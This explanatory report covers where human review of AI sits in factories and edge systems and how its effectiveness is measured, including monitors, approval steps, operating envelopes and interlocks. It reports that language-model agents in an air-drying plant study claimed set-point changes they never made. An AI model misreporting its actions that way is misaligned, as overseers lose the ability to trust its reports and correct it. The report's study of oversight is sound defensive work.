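# Human review of AI in factories and edge systems: where it is placed and how its effectiveness is measured

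## What does human review of an industrial AI system consist of?

Human review of industrial AI means checking what an AI system decides, recommends or does in a factory, and correcting it when it is wrong. For example, an inspector rechecks a circuit board that a camera system has flagged as faulty, or an engineer reads a software change before it goes out to the computers on the factory floor. Companies assign people to this work because an AI system's mistakes can send a bad part to a customer, stop production or injure someone. The law also requires a human check for some uses.

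Researchers expected people to stay on as supervisors before today's AI systems existed. Turner, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Human in the Loop*, reviewed about a hundred papers on automated manufacturing and concluded that even the most autonomous factories would at first still need human supervisors. The supervisor's work depends on what the plant uses the AI to do.

### Four common uses

In visual inspection, a camera photographs each item and a model classifies it as good or defective. At Siemens' electronics plant in Erlangen, Germany, engineers used to wait several weeks for physical prototypes of a new circuit board before they could train the vision system. In October 2026 the company reported that AI now generates realistic images from the board's digital model, so training can start before any board exists. The inspector on such a line may be checking a model trained on few or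 no images of real boards of that type.

Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings, such as vibration or temperature, to estimate when a machine will fail so that a crew can repair it first. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, gives a hypothetical example involving an industrial generator. The owner wants 30 days' warning of a failure, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The risk is that a wrong prediction leads the crew to replace sound equipment. The reviewer is whoever decides whether to act on a warning. That person also has to notice when the system fails to give a warning it should have given, which is harder.

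A set point is the target value that a controller holds, such as an oven's temperature. An AI system can recommend a new set point to save energy or reduce scrap, and a process operator decides whether to enter it. The operator often cannot tell from the recommendation alone whether it is right, because the evidence is the quality of the products that later leave the oven.

The newest of the four uses is the agent, a program that carries out a task in several steps and has some freedom in how it does so. When new orders reach the Erlangen plant, an agent generates several production plans and shows human planners how each would affect the plant's targets. A simulation of the whole factory tests the plans before they are used. Siemens estimates possible savings of up to 20%. Another Siemens agent writes code for the small industrial computers that run machines, tests it and fixes its errors.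 According to Siemens' *How industrial AI is reshaping automation engineering*, engineers then review output instead of building from scratch. In November 2026 Siemens extended that agent to control systems for chemical, pharmaceutical and oil and gas plants.

The Erlangen factory has about 1,000 employees and uses more than 100 AI algorithms. People can't watch all of these systems all the time, so somebody has to choose what they will review.

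### Operational technology and the edge

Operational technology consists of the computers and controllers that monitor and run physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. Engineers often sort it into levels using the Purdue model. Sensors and motors are at the bottom, followed by local controllers, the screens from which operators supervise a line, systems that cover a whole site, and business networks at the top. CISA places predictive models mostly in the levels up to and including site-wide systems, and large language models mostly in the business networks. An agent that writes controller code doesn't fit neatly into this division, since its output ends up near the bottom.

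The level affects how much time a reviewer has. A maintenance recommendation can go through the plant's ordinary procedure for approving changes. CISA warns that when an AI system acts directly on the controls, a problem can grow before any operator notices it.

An edge system does its computing on or near the machine that produces the data, instead of in a distant data centre. A camera with its own processor can inspect a board while it is still on the conveyor, and can keep working if the outside connection fails. Some modern controllers already run small models this way to detect anomalies.

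A company with hundreds of these devices cannot easily maintain each one by hand. Edge orchestration software controls which programs and models run on which edge devices, and updates, moves or stops them. Common rules for it are still being developed, and one project, Margo, released a first public preview of its specification in January 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Margo Initiative Accelerates Interoperable Edge Application Management with Preview Release 1* (2026). In *Workload Deployment*, a draft page of that specification, a central fleet manager keeps a description of what each device should run and with which settings. A program on the device fetches the description, applies it and reports back.

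Language models have begun to take part in such decisions. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services*, compared 39 studies and found that the models mostly interpret requests and propose plans, while other components check whether a plan is feasible, authorise it and carry it out. Those components can be ordinary software, so a model's plan may be carried out without a person approving it.

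### In the loop, on the loop

A human reviewer can be "in the loop" or "on the loop". A person in the loop must approve the AI's action before it happens. For example, when an AI system recommends scrapping a batch of castings, the batch stays in quarantine until a quality inspector signs. A person on the loop watches the AI act by itself and can stop or correct it, as when a robot arm removes every board that a camera flags while a line supervisor follows the reject rate and can halt the arm.

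Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by what happens when the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system produces no output, so they compare the person to a gate. With a human on the loop, the system carries on, and the person is more like a switch. By this test, an operator is on the loop if a screen announces that a change will take effect in 30 seconds unless the operator cancels it, even if the screen also has an "approve" button. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between required approval and timed veto, whereas an older, widely used scale of automation treats that change as one more step towards machine control.

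A person on the loop can act before or after the AI makes a decision, as well as during it. Baum and Laux include the engineer who reviews the previous day's logs and adjusts the system, and the one who sets in advance the limits within which the AI may act without approval (its operating envelope). Both can change the conditions for later decisions, but neither can stop a particular bad decision inside those limits.

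Machine-learning researchers also use "human in the loop" to mean a person who labels training data, often the examples the model is least certain about. This work shapes the next version of the model but does not block anything the current version does. Factories tend to combine labeling with review of the AI's decisions. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the system recommends, the operator decides, and the operator's feedback also trains the diagnostic models. An inspector who clicks "not a defect" may therefore release a board and label its picture at the same time. Only the release is a check on the AI's decision, so a plant cannot treat the number of labels as evidence of review.

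The experts interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that human in the loop, meaning approval in advance, is the current default, and many expected a shift to human on the loop. One of them, speaking about the energy industry, wanted to build up confidence in the system first and then "incrementally release the human". It is harder for a plant to know whether that confidence is justified, because the answer depends on what the human check was achieving.

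### A working definition of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight by its purpose, because a person can be in the right place and still do nothing useful. It defines oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe. The definition came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany.

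The word "deliberate" in the definition excludes chance discoveries, such as when a forklift driver happens to notice a cracked housing but has not been given the job, training or authority to keep looking for such faults. The definition also makes monitoring and intervening depend on practical conditions. To monitor, an overseer needs the right information and must notice it and read it correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs authority, skill and an action that is feasible in the time available. For example, an inspector who sees the AI's verdict beside a blurred thumbnail lacks the right information. Even with a sharp image, the inspector lacks the necessary authority if they are not allowed to stop the line.

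Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks at the AI's behaviour over many cases and changes the system or the work around it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. The framework's own test cases are hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, none of them a factory. On a line that inspects circuit boards, the layers might look like this:

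| Layer | Who | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Inspector at the review station | The image of one board and the AI's verdict on it | Overrule the verdict, hold the board, stop the line |
| Systemic | Quality engineer and the vision system's developer | Trends over days or weeks: share of boards flagged, faults that later tests or customers find | Change the flagging threshold, retrain the model, limit it to certain board types |
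| Compliance | Quality or safety officer | Whether the checks meet the law, the customer's contract and the plant's procedures | Order a correction, suspend use of the AI |

Reviewers at different layers catch different errors. If dust slowly dims the camera's lamp, each verdict may still look plausible to the inspector, and the fault shows only in the weekly trend. A hairline crack on one board doesn't show in the trend. Reviewers therefore have to share information between layers, for example when the inspector reports that the AI keeps flagging the same harmless scratch.

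Baum and Laux regard oversight as always corrective, so they count an inspector who must press "approve" for each board to keep production moving as, in that capacity, part of the production process. Like Gaube and colleagues, they accept that the same person can also hold an oversight role, but the two roles conflict. Where a plant cannot avoid combining them, Baum and Laux recommend an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance layer.

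What effective oversight demands also varies. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding forms:

- Handover: a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the edge of its competence. On the inspection line, the camera breaks down and the inspector goes back to checking boards by eye.
- Error detection: a person finds wrong outputs while the AI appears to be working normally, and decides whether to overrule them.
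- Synergy: the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

Detecting errors does not guarantee synergy. Suppose the AI gives wrong verdicts on 20 of 1,000 boards, and the inspector corrects 8 of them but also overrules 10 correct verdicts. The line now makes 22 mistakes instead of 20. The most demanding form therefore requires a reviewer to accept the AI's verdict when it is right.

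### The four outcomes of a check

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, a term from psychology for deciding whether something is present when the evidence is uncertain. Any check of this type has four possible outcomes. For a camera system that looks for defects they are:

| | AI flags the board | AI passes the board |
|---|---|---|
| Board is defective | Hit | Miss |
| Board is good | False alarm | Correct rejection |

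The term "correct rejection" can confuse people in manufacturing, where a "reject" is a bad part. In signal detection, the checker rejects the idea that a fault is present, so a correct rejection is a good board that the checker passes. Factories call a false alarm a "false call", which is a good item that the AI flags as defective. An "escape" is a defective item that passes every check, so a defect the camera misses becomes an escape only if no later check catches it.

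On a hypothetical line that produces 10,000 boards, 100 are defective, and the camera flags 95 of them. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 good boards, or 198 false alarms. The inspector therefore receives 293 flagged boards, of which only about a third are defective. A high overall accuracy can hide this share of false alarms. CISA advises operators to know how false alarms compare with true ones in their own systems.

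The inspector's check has the same four outcomes, but the inspector is looking for wrong verdicts by the AI. Suppose the inspector recognises 180 of the 198 false calls and releases those boards (hits), but lets the other 18 go to scrap (misses). Of the 95 real defects, the inspector confirms 90 (correct rejections) and releases 5 by mistake (false alarms). Assuming no later test, the line now has 10 escapes, 5 that the camera missed and 5 that the inspector released. If the plant had scrapped every board the camera flagged, it would have had 5 escapes but lost 198 good boards instead of 18.

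The inspector saves 180 good boards but doubles the number of defective ones that reach customers. That could be sensible or terrible, depending on what the boards control. Most people wouldn't expect this result when they hear that a human checks the AI's decisions. An inspector who sees only flagged boards cannot find the 5 defective ones that the camera missed.

### Presence and effect

In this example the plant's records would show 293 boards and 293 human decisions even if the inspector had pressed a button each time without looking. This rubber-stamping is made more likely by automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation, or the lack of one, instead of checking the evidence. Gaube and colleagues warn that merely having overseers does not guarantee any reduction in risk and may create an illusion of control. A company under that illusion may drop other safeguards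 because it believes a person is catching the errors.

Research on factories offers limited help so far. *Human-in-the-Loop* (Lantu, Lestari and Putri, 2026) reviews 134 publications, with a focus on highly automated "dark" factories, and identifies the lack of standardised performance metrics as a gap. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* likewise finds that theory is much further along than validation in the field. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) collects the work of seminar participants, who proposed measuring, among other things, whether overseers detect erroneous outputs and override them. Both measures require knowing which outputs were erroneous. A signature is not evidence of this, and neither is agreement between the inspector and the AI, since both may be wrong about the same board. The plant needs a correct answer from another source, such as an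 electrical test or a deliberately planted fault.

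## Where in a plant can a person check what the AI does?

A plant can assign a person to check an AI system at seven defined places, called review points: when it chooses the training data, releases a model, limits what the model may change, approves a single action, watches the system run, samples past decisions, and investigates an incident. Mistakes are easy to correct at the early points because the AI has not yet affected a product, but the reviewer has to predict how the system will behave. Later reviewers can see how it behaved but have fewer ways to undo the result.

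Most plants need more than one of these points. For AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends human approval of certain steps, live monitoring with the option to interrupt, audits afterwards, and a way to reverse the agent's actions.

### Before the AI acts

A person reviewing training data for an inspection camera looks at photographs and their labels. Suppose 40 of 5,000 pictures show a lifted solder joint, and all 40 come from one shift under the same lamp. An experienced inspector can notice this, and the plant only has to take more pictures to fix it. CISA notes that data on unusual, safety-related situations is hard to capture and that collecting it takes operators' expertise. But nobody can tell from the photographs exactly what a model will learn from them, or how it will react to a new supplier's shinier solder.

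Wrong labels are much harder to find after this stage. If inspectors have labelled harmless scratches as cracks throughout the collection, the test images contain the same mistake, and the model gets a good score for repeating it.

The person who approves the model for release sees how many defects it missed in testing, how many good boards it flagged and how the current version did on the same boards. CISA recommends testing first on dedicated equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, and finally on the line. A company with many devices can also send the update to a few of them first. If the new version performs poorly, the plant can reinstall the old one, but boards that the new version passed may already have shipped.

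A release test can fail to reveal rare errors. A model that misses 1% of defective boards has about a one in twenty chance of catching every board in a test set of 300 defective ones.

The approval also covers only the version the plant tested. A model that keeps learning in production gradually becomes a different one, which is one reason to freeze it before release. PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates, published draft European rules on AI in medicines manufacturing that apply to static models, which do not adapt in use. The draft also excluded generative AI from critical uses, but the European Medicines Agency was reassessing that exclusion in mid-2026, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*.

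A simulation can do part of the release check for changes to a controller. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes a system for machines that process material in long continuous rolls. Language models propose changes to the controls, and every change must pass a simulation before it reaches the machine. A simulation can show that a proposed controller is unstable, but it won't show the effect of a worn roller if the engineers modelled the roller as new.

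An engineer who limits what the AI may change does not look at AI outputs at all. The engineer studies the equipment's ratings and past production, then decides which values the AI may write, how far it may move them and how fast. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested an operating envelope of this kind on a working air-drying plant in South Korea. Language-model agents tried to bring the temperature or dew point of the air into a target range by changing one permitted set point. Every command went through a fixed program, which checked:

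- whether the agent was allowed to change that set point
- whether the new value was within the permitted range
- whether a person had recently changed something at the plant
- whether the change respected limits on the size of each step, on the change per hour and in total, and on the waiting time between changes

The program refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen were for set points the agent was not allowed to change, nine would have exceeded the total limit, and one was too large a step. The agents still reached the target range in 12 of 14 runs.

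Joo and Kim had not told the agents the limits, so the agents could learn them only by being refused. The 25 refusals therefore do not mean that the agents attempted 25 dangerous actions. Eleven of the refused commands concerned a chilled-water set point that the plant's own knowledge base recommends adjusting together with the permitted one. The result shows that limits in software can hold while an agent repeatedly sends commands outside them, but it comes from one plant with a slow process, where the chamber temperature takes hours to settle.

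A 2 °C increase in oven temperature may be within the limits and still be wrong for today's material. The engineer can tighten the limits at any time, but this does not restore parts already overheated.

### While the AI is running

A person who approves single actions sees the proposal and whatever evidence comes with it. The action hasn't happened yet, so refusing it only causes a delay. However, this reviewer sees only what the AI proposes. Like the inspector who receives only flagged boards, a planner who approves maintenance orders never sees a failing pump if the system raised no order for it.

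The evidence may also be wrong if it comes from the AI. In at least four of their 14 runs, Joo and Kim found that agents reported set-point changes they had not made. One agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes in that time, with readings that appeared to confirm four of them. It twice read a set point that had not moved and attributed the difference to the plant. The approver therefore needs readings directly from the equipment, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends comparing agents' reports with system logs.

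During monitoring, the reviewer watches trends and alarms across many decisions. This can reveal drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as materials, products or machines change. For a maintenance system, CISA suggests a statistical check on the predictions. If the system usually predicts 5 to 10 hours of downtime a week and one morning predicts 60, someone should find out why. The reviewer can stop the next action and hold products that are still on site. Monitoring misses single errors, such as the hairline crack mentioned earlier, and a harmful action may be over before the trend changes.

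### After the AI has acted

Sampling lets a person examine decisions that nobody questioned at the time. A quality engineer might take 50 boards that the camera passed and test them electrically. If any fail, the engineer can quarantine the rest of the batch if it is still in the warehouse, but the plant has to recall it if it has shipped.

A small sample will usually miss a rare error. On the hypothetical line described earlier, the camera passed 9,707 boards, of which 5 were defective. A random sample of 50 of those boards has about a 1 in 40 chance of including a defective one. Sampling is much better at catching common errors, such as when a model has started to pass every board with a certain solder fault.

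An incident review covers only errors that someone has recognised as incidents. The investigators know which outcome was bad, and they try to work out which output, label or limit contributed to it. They cannot undo the incident, but they can change any earlier step in the process. They need a record that the AI could not have altered. CISA recommends logging AI decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person's approval before any logs are deleted. It also prioritises reviewing cases in which a safeguard blocked an action or a person refused one, so the plant can learn from errors that did no damage.

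A lesson from an incident does not automatically reach the AI. Joo and Kim replayed real incidents from their plant and asked AI agents to diagnose them. When the lesson from an earlier investigation was only in a searchable journal, the agents seldom looked for it. In one part of the study, they used the search tool in 4 of 80 trials. In a separate comparison, the agents' average score for diagnosing an oscillating dryer was 0.885 with the lesson in their instructions and 0.642 with it only in the journal. Investigators therefore have to change the AI's instructions, data or limits as well as file a report.

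### How to choose between the review points

Where to place the check depends on how serious a mistake would be, whether the plant could undo it, how much time there is to check, and whether a person could recognise the mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* uses consequence, reversibility and uncertainty as criteria.

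An AI's decision can often be reversed only for a limited time. A rejected board can be recovered until someone shreds it, and an order for a bearing can be cancelled until the supplier ships it. A plant can sometimes give reviewers more time by delaying the irreversible step, for instance by emptying the scrap bin at the end of the shift instead of every hour.

The consequences of an action also depend on what the plant is doing at the time. Manufacturing Today gives the example of stopping a machine, which may be harmless during a planned changeover but disastrous during a time-sensitive process. A fixed label such as "low risk" can therefore sometimes be wrong.

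Plants can easily overlook whether a person is able to verify the AI's output. An inspector can check a reported crack by looking at a photograph that shows it, but needs an X-ray to check for a hidden void in a joint. CISA suggests training staff to validate AI outputs with other sensors or their own senses. For example, a mechanic might touch a motor that the system reports as overheating. If no such evidence is available in time, an approval step adds a signature and a delay but no information. The plant would do better to test the action on a small batch, or to limit it so tightly that a mistake does little harm.

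People should decide in advance when an agent's action needs approval. The Australian Signals Directorate says that designers or operators must make this decision and not leave it to the agent. Otherwise, an agent that underestimates how serious an action is could take it without asking for approval.

### The time test

A human check can prevent harm only if the whole response finishes before the harm occurs:

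*detection time + notification time + decision time + actuation time < time until harm*

Detection ends when the system registers the problem, and notification ends when the reviewer is aware of it. The decision includes looking at the evidence. Actuation is the time the equipment needs to respond, such as the seconds a conveyor takes to stop. These terms correspond closely to the parts of a safety alarm listed in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator: a sensor, an alarm, a response by the operator, and the equipment that carries it out.

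If a line moves 2 parts per second and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to answer, 60 parts pass during the review. If a worn tool is damaging every part, all 60 are bad, as are those that pass while the system detects the fault and carries out the stop. This may be acceptable if the parts are cheap brackets that someone can collect at the end of the line, but not if they go straight into sealed assemblies.

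When only individual parts are in doubt, the plant can send them to a side lane and let the others continue. The reviewer can then take time over each part but may not get through all of them. Suppose a line makes 57,600 parts in an eight-hour shift and the camera flags 2% of them, sending 1,152 to the side lane. At 30 seconds each, one reviewer working without a break can check 960, which leaves 192 unchecked. The plant then has to add a reviewer, flag fewer parts or accept shorter checks.

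In chemical plants, engineers calculate the time until harm from the physics of the process. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it as follows:

*process safety time = (value at which harm occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) ÷ rate of change*

Akintoye and Harrow applied this to a unit that separates xylene, a chemical used to make plastics. One alarm sounded when the gas leaving a compressor reached 80 °C, and the design limit was 120 °C. At an illustrative rate of 8 °C a minute, the operator would have 40 ÷ 8 = 5 minutes before the gas reached the limit. Real rates are not constant, so they checked their estimates with a simulation of the unit.

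Akintoye and Harrow simulated three scenarios (high temperature, high pressure and low liquid level). EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, recommends giving an operator a minimum of about 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. All three scenarios left far less time, so Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an alarm would not be an effective safety layer in any of them.

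The 20 to 30 minutes apply to an operator who has to work out what is going wrong in a complex process, so they are not a rule for an inspector looking at a picture. EEMUA's *Operator Response Time* defines the term as the time available between the alarm and the moment when action is required to prevent the consequences. This is easy to confuse with the time operators actually take, which a plant still has to measure for its own operators, preferably on a night shift with other alarms sounding.

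### When approval has to give way

If the response takes too long, the plant may be able to detect the problem earlier or hold the product longer. Otherwise, it has to let a machine act without waiting for approval. It can do this with an operating envelope or an automatic interlock.

An envelope, or set of approved limits, suits frequent actions that each do little harm. An AI system that adjusts a dryer every minute can't wait for approval each time, but an engineer can approve limits once, in advance and with time to think. For one of their tasks, Joo and Kim used a range of 15 to 21 °C and a maximum total change of 3 °C. Outside the range, the system has to stop and request approval.

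An interlock is a control that blocks or stops an action whenever a set condition occurs. For example, an interlock stops a robot when someone opens the gate to its cell. Interlocks are for harm that comes faster than a person can respond, or that is too serious to depend on a person's response. *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) is a nuclear industry standard for deciding which safety actions operators may perform and which must be automatic.

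An automatic response must also pass the time test. InstMC, Britain's Institute of Measurement and Control, adds up the response times of the sensor, the logic and the final element, such as a valve. The total must be less than the process safety time minus any delay in the trip setting. InstMC uses the response times expected at the end of the equipment's service life, because equipment can slow with age.

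Suppose 10 seconds are available after subtracting that delay. The sensor takes 1 second, the logic 0.5 seconds and a new valve 7 seconds, for a total of 8.5 seconds. If the valve slows by 5% of its original time each year, it takes 10.5 seconds after ten years. The total is then 12 seconds, and the interlock no longer works in time.

### What the 2025 guidance recommends

In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and other partners issued guidance on AI in operational technology. It is for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water, but much of it also applies to ordinary factories. Its central principle is that "humans are responsible for functional safety", which means protecting people and property from what the equipment does.

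CISA recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. Where an AI system does update control logic, the guidance suggests points at which a person can intervene. A safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the process state could trigger the intervention. For example, if an AI system tries to speed up a pump while an independent pressure gauge reads high, the change could wait for an operator.

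CISA gives both safety and latency (delay) as reasons for this limit, but a person usually adds more delay than the AI does. Human approval can work for a process that takes hours to respond. On a fast process, the same principle makes more sense if people approve the limits in advance and conventional controls handle the rapid action.

The guidance is strictest about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, partly because they can invent plausible but false information. A language model might summarise the alarms from a press, but it should not decide whether the press can run with its guard open.

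CISA also recommends that every process that uses AI have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails. The plant operator should set performance and safety thresholds below which this happens, and should include ways to bypass or replace the AI in its safety and incident procedures. CISA leaves the threshold values to the operator. It also warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. The manual fallback therefore depends on whether the crew has practiced recently.

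### Four decisions

These criteria can be applied to four decisions that an AI system might make in a factory:

| Decision | Cost of a mistake | Can the plant undo it? | Time for review | Can a person verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a circuit board | Usually one board; more if a defective board is released | Yes, until scrapping or shipment | Minutes to hours in a side bin | Often, if the defect is visible |
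| Reorder a spare part | Price of the part, or downtime if it is missing | Often, until the supplier ships | Hours or days | Yes, from stock and maintenance records |
| Change a production recipe | Possibly every product made afterwards | The setting yes, the products often not | Usually hours or more | Rarely before a trial |
| Shut down a line | Lost production, or injury if the line keeps running | Restart may be slow or damage material | From milliseconds to days | Depends on the reason for stopping |

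The camera can divert a suspicious board without approval because the diversion can be undone. A person should check the board before it goes to scrap. The plant also needs to sample boards that the camera passed.

For routine reorders, the plant can set limits on price and quantity, let the system order within them, and have a buyer check a sample of the orders once a week instead of approving each one. A buyer should still approve the order for an expensive gearbox with a six-month delivery time. The buyer should also look for parts that are running low but haven't been reordered, because the system sends no approval request when it misses a reorder.

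A recipe sets the ingredients, temperatures and times for a product. As with a set point, approving a recipe on screen is a weak check because its effects show up later, in the products. An engineer can instead approve a trial batch, test the products and then release the new recipe, perhaps with narrow limits on later adjustments. The review has to wait until the effect is visible. In the air-drying plant, the chamber temperature took about three hours to complete two thirds of its response to a change, so a reviewer who checked after ten minutes would have seen almost no change.

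Where a person should check an AI's decision to stop the line depends on the reason for stopping. If somebody may be in danger, an interlock separate from the AI should stop the machine immediately. If the AI predicts that a bearing will fail in two days, a person has time to inspect it. Process Improvement Institute's *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2026) notes that people can recognise false alarms and prevent unnecessary shutdowns. The institute is a consultancy, but its argument is reasonable when there is enough time for a person to check.

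A reviewer must have enough information to tell a false alarm from a real one. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a security agent that reads six counts of network traffic and then decides whether to reboot a live industrial process. A reviewer could not tell from those six counts what was in the pipes or whether the process would survive a restart. A plant might let an AI system stop a machine but require a person to check that nobody is inside and then restart it.

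### Should a person approve every action?

Each of the four decisions leads to a different arrangement, which is an example of graded approval. Some companies and security agencies are more cautious, and there is a serious case for having a person approve everything.

A single rule is easy to understand and audit, and nobody can put an action in the wrong category. Graded approval also assumes that the plant can judge actions one at a time. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may combine tools or actions in unexpected sequences that turn minor errors into major ones. In an August notice prompted by an incident with an AI agent, the Directorate (2026) recommended having a human review, approve and monitor agents' actions. The false reports in the air-drying plant are another reason for caution. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) suggests that language-model agents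 in process plants could first advise on non-critical matters before they get direct control.

The objection to having a person approve every action is mostly about volume. If agents propose 400 actions in an eight-hour shift and a proper check takes 3 minutes, the checks take 20 hours, so the plant would need two and a half people doing nothing else. If preset limits covered 360 of those actions, one person could check the other 40 in two hours. Manufacturing Today describes a system that works through the night and leaves a long queue of recommendations for the morning, when some may be out of date.

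Panigrahi (2026), in *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*, argues that operators who must sign off every reorder and schedule change start to approve them by reflex. The article proposes three zones. The agent handles familiar, low-risk work alone, pauses for quick confirmation when a case is moderately risky or new, and hands high-risk or very unfamiliar cases to a person for full review. A plant might use the AI's own confidence estimate to help sort the cases, but it would first have to check whether that estimate is reliable.

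The published evidence for graded approval is weaker than its popularity suggests. Panigrahi is an executive at a company that sells software to manufacturers, and the Manufacturing Today article relies largely on interviews with software companies, which benefit when customers automate more. Neither article reports an experiment that compared the two arrangements in a factory and counted the errors that got through. *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing*, by Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim, reviews research on language models in factories and builds a structure for human oversight from it, but presents that structure as a concept, not a validated design.

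Requiring a person to approve every action is sensible when a system is new, its actions are few and the process can wait. But once reviewers have more actions to approve than they have time to check, some actions get a real check and others don't, so it is better to choose deliberately which ones do. The security agencies also accept that not every action needs a person's approval. In the guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends agreement among several agents for moderate-stakes actions and a person's approval as well for high-stakes ones. Agreement among agents is weak evidence if they use the same model, since they may make the same mistake.

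Graded approval shifts the risk to mistakes by the person who sorts the actions. Panigrahi argues that operations managers should set the boundaries because they know what a missed fault or a needless stop costs on their line, which the software supplier and the IT department usually don't. Manufacturing Today recommends extending an AI system's authority for one class of decision at a time, after comparing its recommendations with those of experienced staff, and reducing it when conditions change. For example, a plant that has let an agent adjust its moulding temperatures for a year would withdraw that permission when it changes plastic supplier, and restore it once the agent's recommendations prove sound on the new material.

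## What changes when the AI runs on many edge devices?

A company that runs one AI model on 300 inspection cameras cannot review each camera the way it would review a single line. The cameras decide within milliseconds, some may lose their connection to the reviewer, and one change can reach all 300.

If a conveyor carries 20 bottles a second past a camera, the device has 50 milliseconds for each bottle, which is too short for a person to review the decision. People can only review the model before it starts work, the bottles it sets aside, and its decisions afterwards. Language models are too slow as well. *Smart Adaptive Computing Across the Continuum* (Vaccarella, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares six systems in which language models help to manage computing or network resources. It describes using these models directly for fine-grained, real-time control as infeasible, and suggests that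 the model work from summaries while faster local programs keep following its last instruction. A human supervisor of edge devices is in much the same position, because they can't keep up with individual decisions either.

When an edge device loses its network connection, it can keep working, but nobody can approve or stop its actions remotely. Researchers have hardly tested this situation. *Multi-agent LLMs on the Cloud-Edge-IoT Continuum* (Moghaddam, Santilli and colleagues, 2026) maps 45 studies of systems in which several language-model agents work together across devices, edge computers and the cloud. Only three focused on keeping agents reachable, preserving their memory or moving them between machines, and none tested its method under the conditions it was meant to handle, such as an intermittent connection.

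When many devices share the same settings, one mistake can affect all of them. An inspector who misreads an instruction affects one station, but a wrong threshold sent to 300 cameras causes the same error at every station. Adding a second camera with the same model as a check adds little, since it will probably miss the same defects. Shared updates also make careful review more practical, because a reviewer who could never examine 300 cameras one by one can spend a whole day on an update that all of them will receive.

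### What an orchestrator does

An edge orchestrator takes several kinds of action, some of which allow more human involvement than others. *AI Lifecycle Zero-Touch Orchestration* (Alberti, Alvarez-Napagao et al., 2024) describes an orchestrator for factories that is part of knowlEdge, an EU-funded platform. When another part of the platform asks to deploy a model, the orchestrator chooses where to run it by comparing computing power, the required response time and the location of the data. Operators do not have to approve each choice, but they can see how much computing capacity each model uses and take manual control at any time.

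Placing a workload is usually the easiest action to undo. The table compares it with four others:

| Action | Approval before | Monitoring during | Review after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a workload on a device | Feasible, but preset rules are enough for routine moves | Yes, from load and response times | Yes, and the company can usually move it back |
| Update a model | Yes, there are normally days to decide | Yes, on a few devices first | Yes, but some products may have shipped |
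| Change a threshold | Yes, at least for values outside a preset range | Partly: the share of flagged items shows at once, missed defects don't | Yes, if a later test finds the misses |
| Isolate a device from the network | Often too slow during an attack, so people approve the rule in advance | Only on site, because the device stops reporting | Yes, before anyone reconnects it |
| Restart a device | Yes, unless the fault is urgent | Yes, by checking that it comes back | Yes, if the device saves its log first |

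Even a small change to the flagging threshold deserves attention. Suppose the cameras give each board a defect score between 0 and 1, and the orchestrator raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. The cameras now flag fewer boards, which shortens the inspectors' queue. The cameras may also be missing more defects, so a shorter queue is not enough to show an improvement.

A model can become less accurate when its incoming data changes, even while processor and memory use remain normal. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) makes this point in a review of 44 studies of how companies and researchers apply responsible-AI principles in working systems. A display of computing load therefore helps with placement and restarts, but an operator needs separate evidence about accuracy. The knowlEdge design includes separate monitoring for declining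 model performance.

Isolating or restarting a device also has physical effects. If a camera takes 90 seconds to restart on a line that moves 2 parts per second, 180 parts pass without inspection. Before approving the restart, someone has to decide whether to stop the line, send those parts to a side lane or let them pass uninspected.

### When no reviewer can be reached

A device can't receive instructions after it loses its connection, so people have to decide beforehand what it should do and store that rule on the device. The device can continue within limits, hold the item or stop safely.

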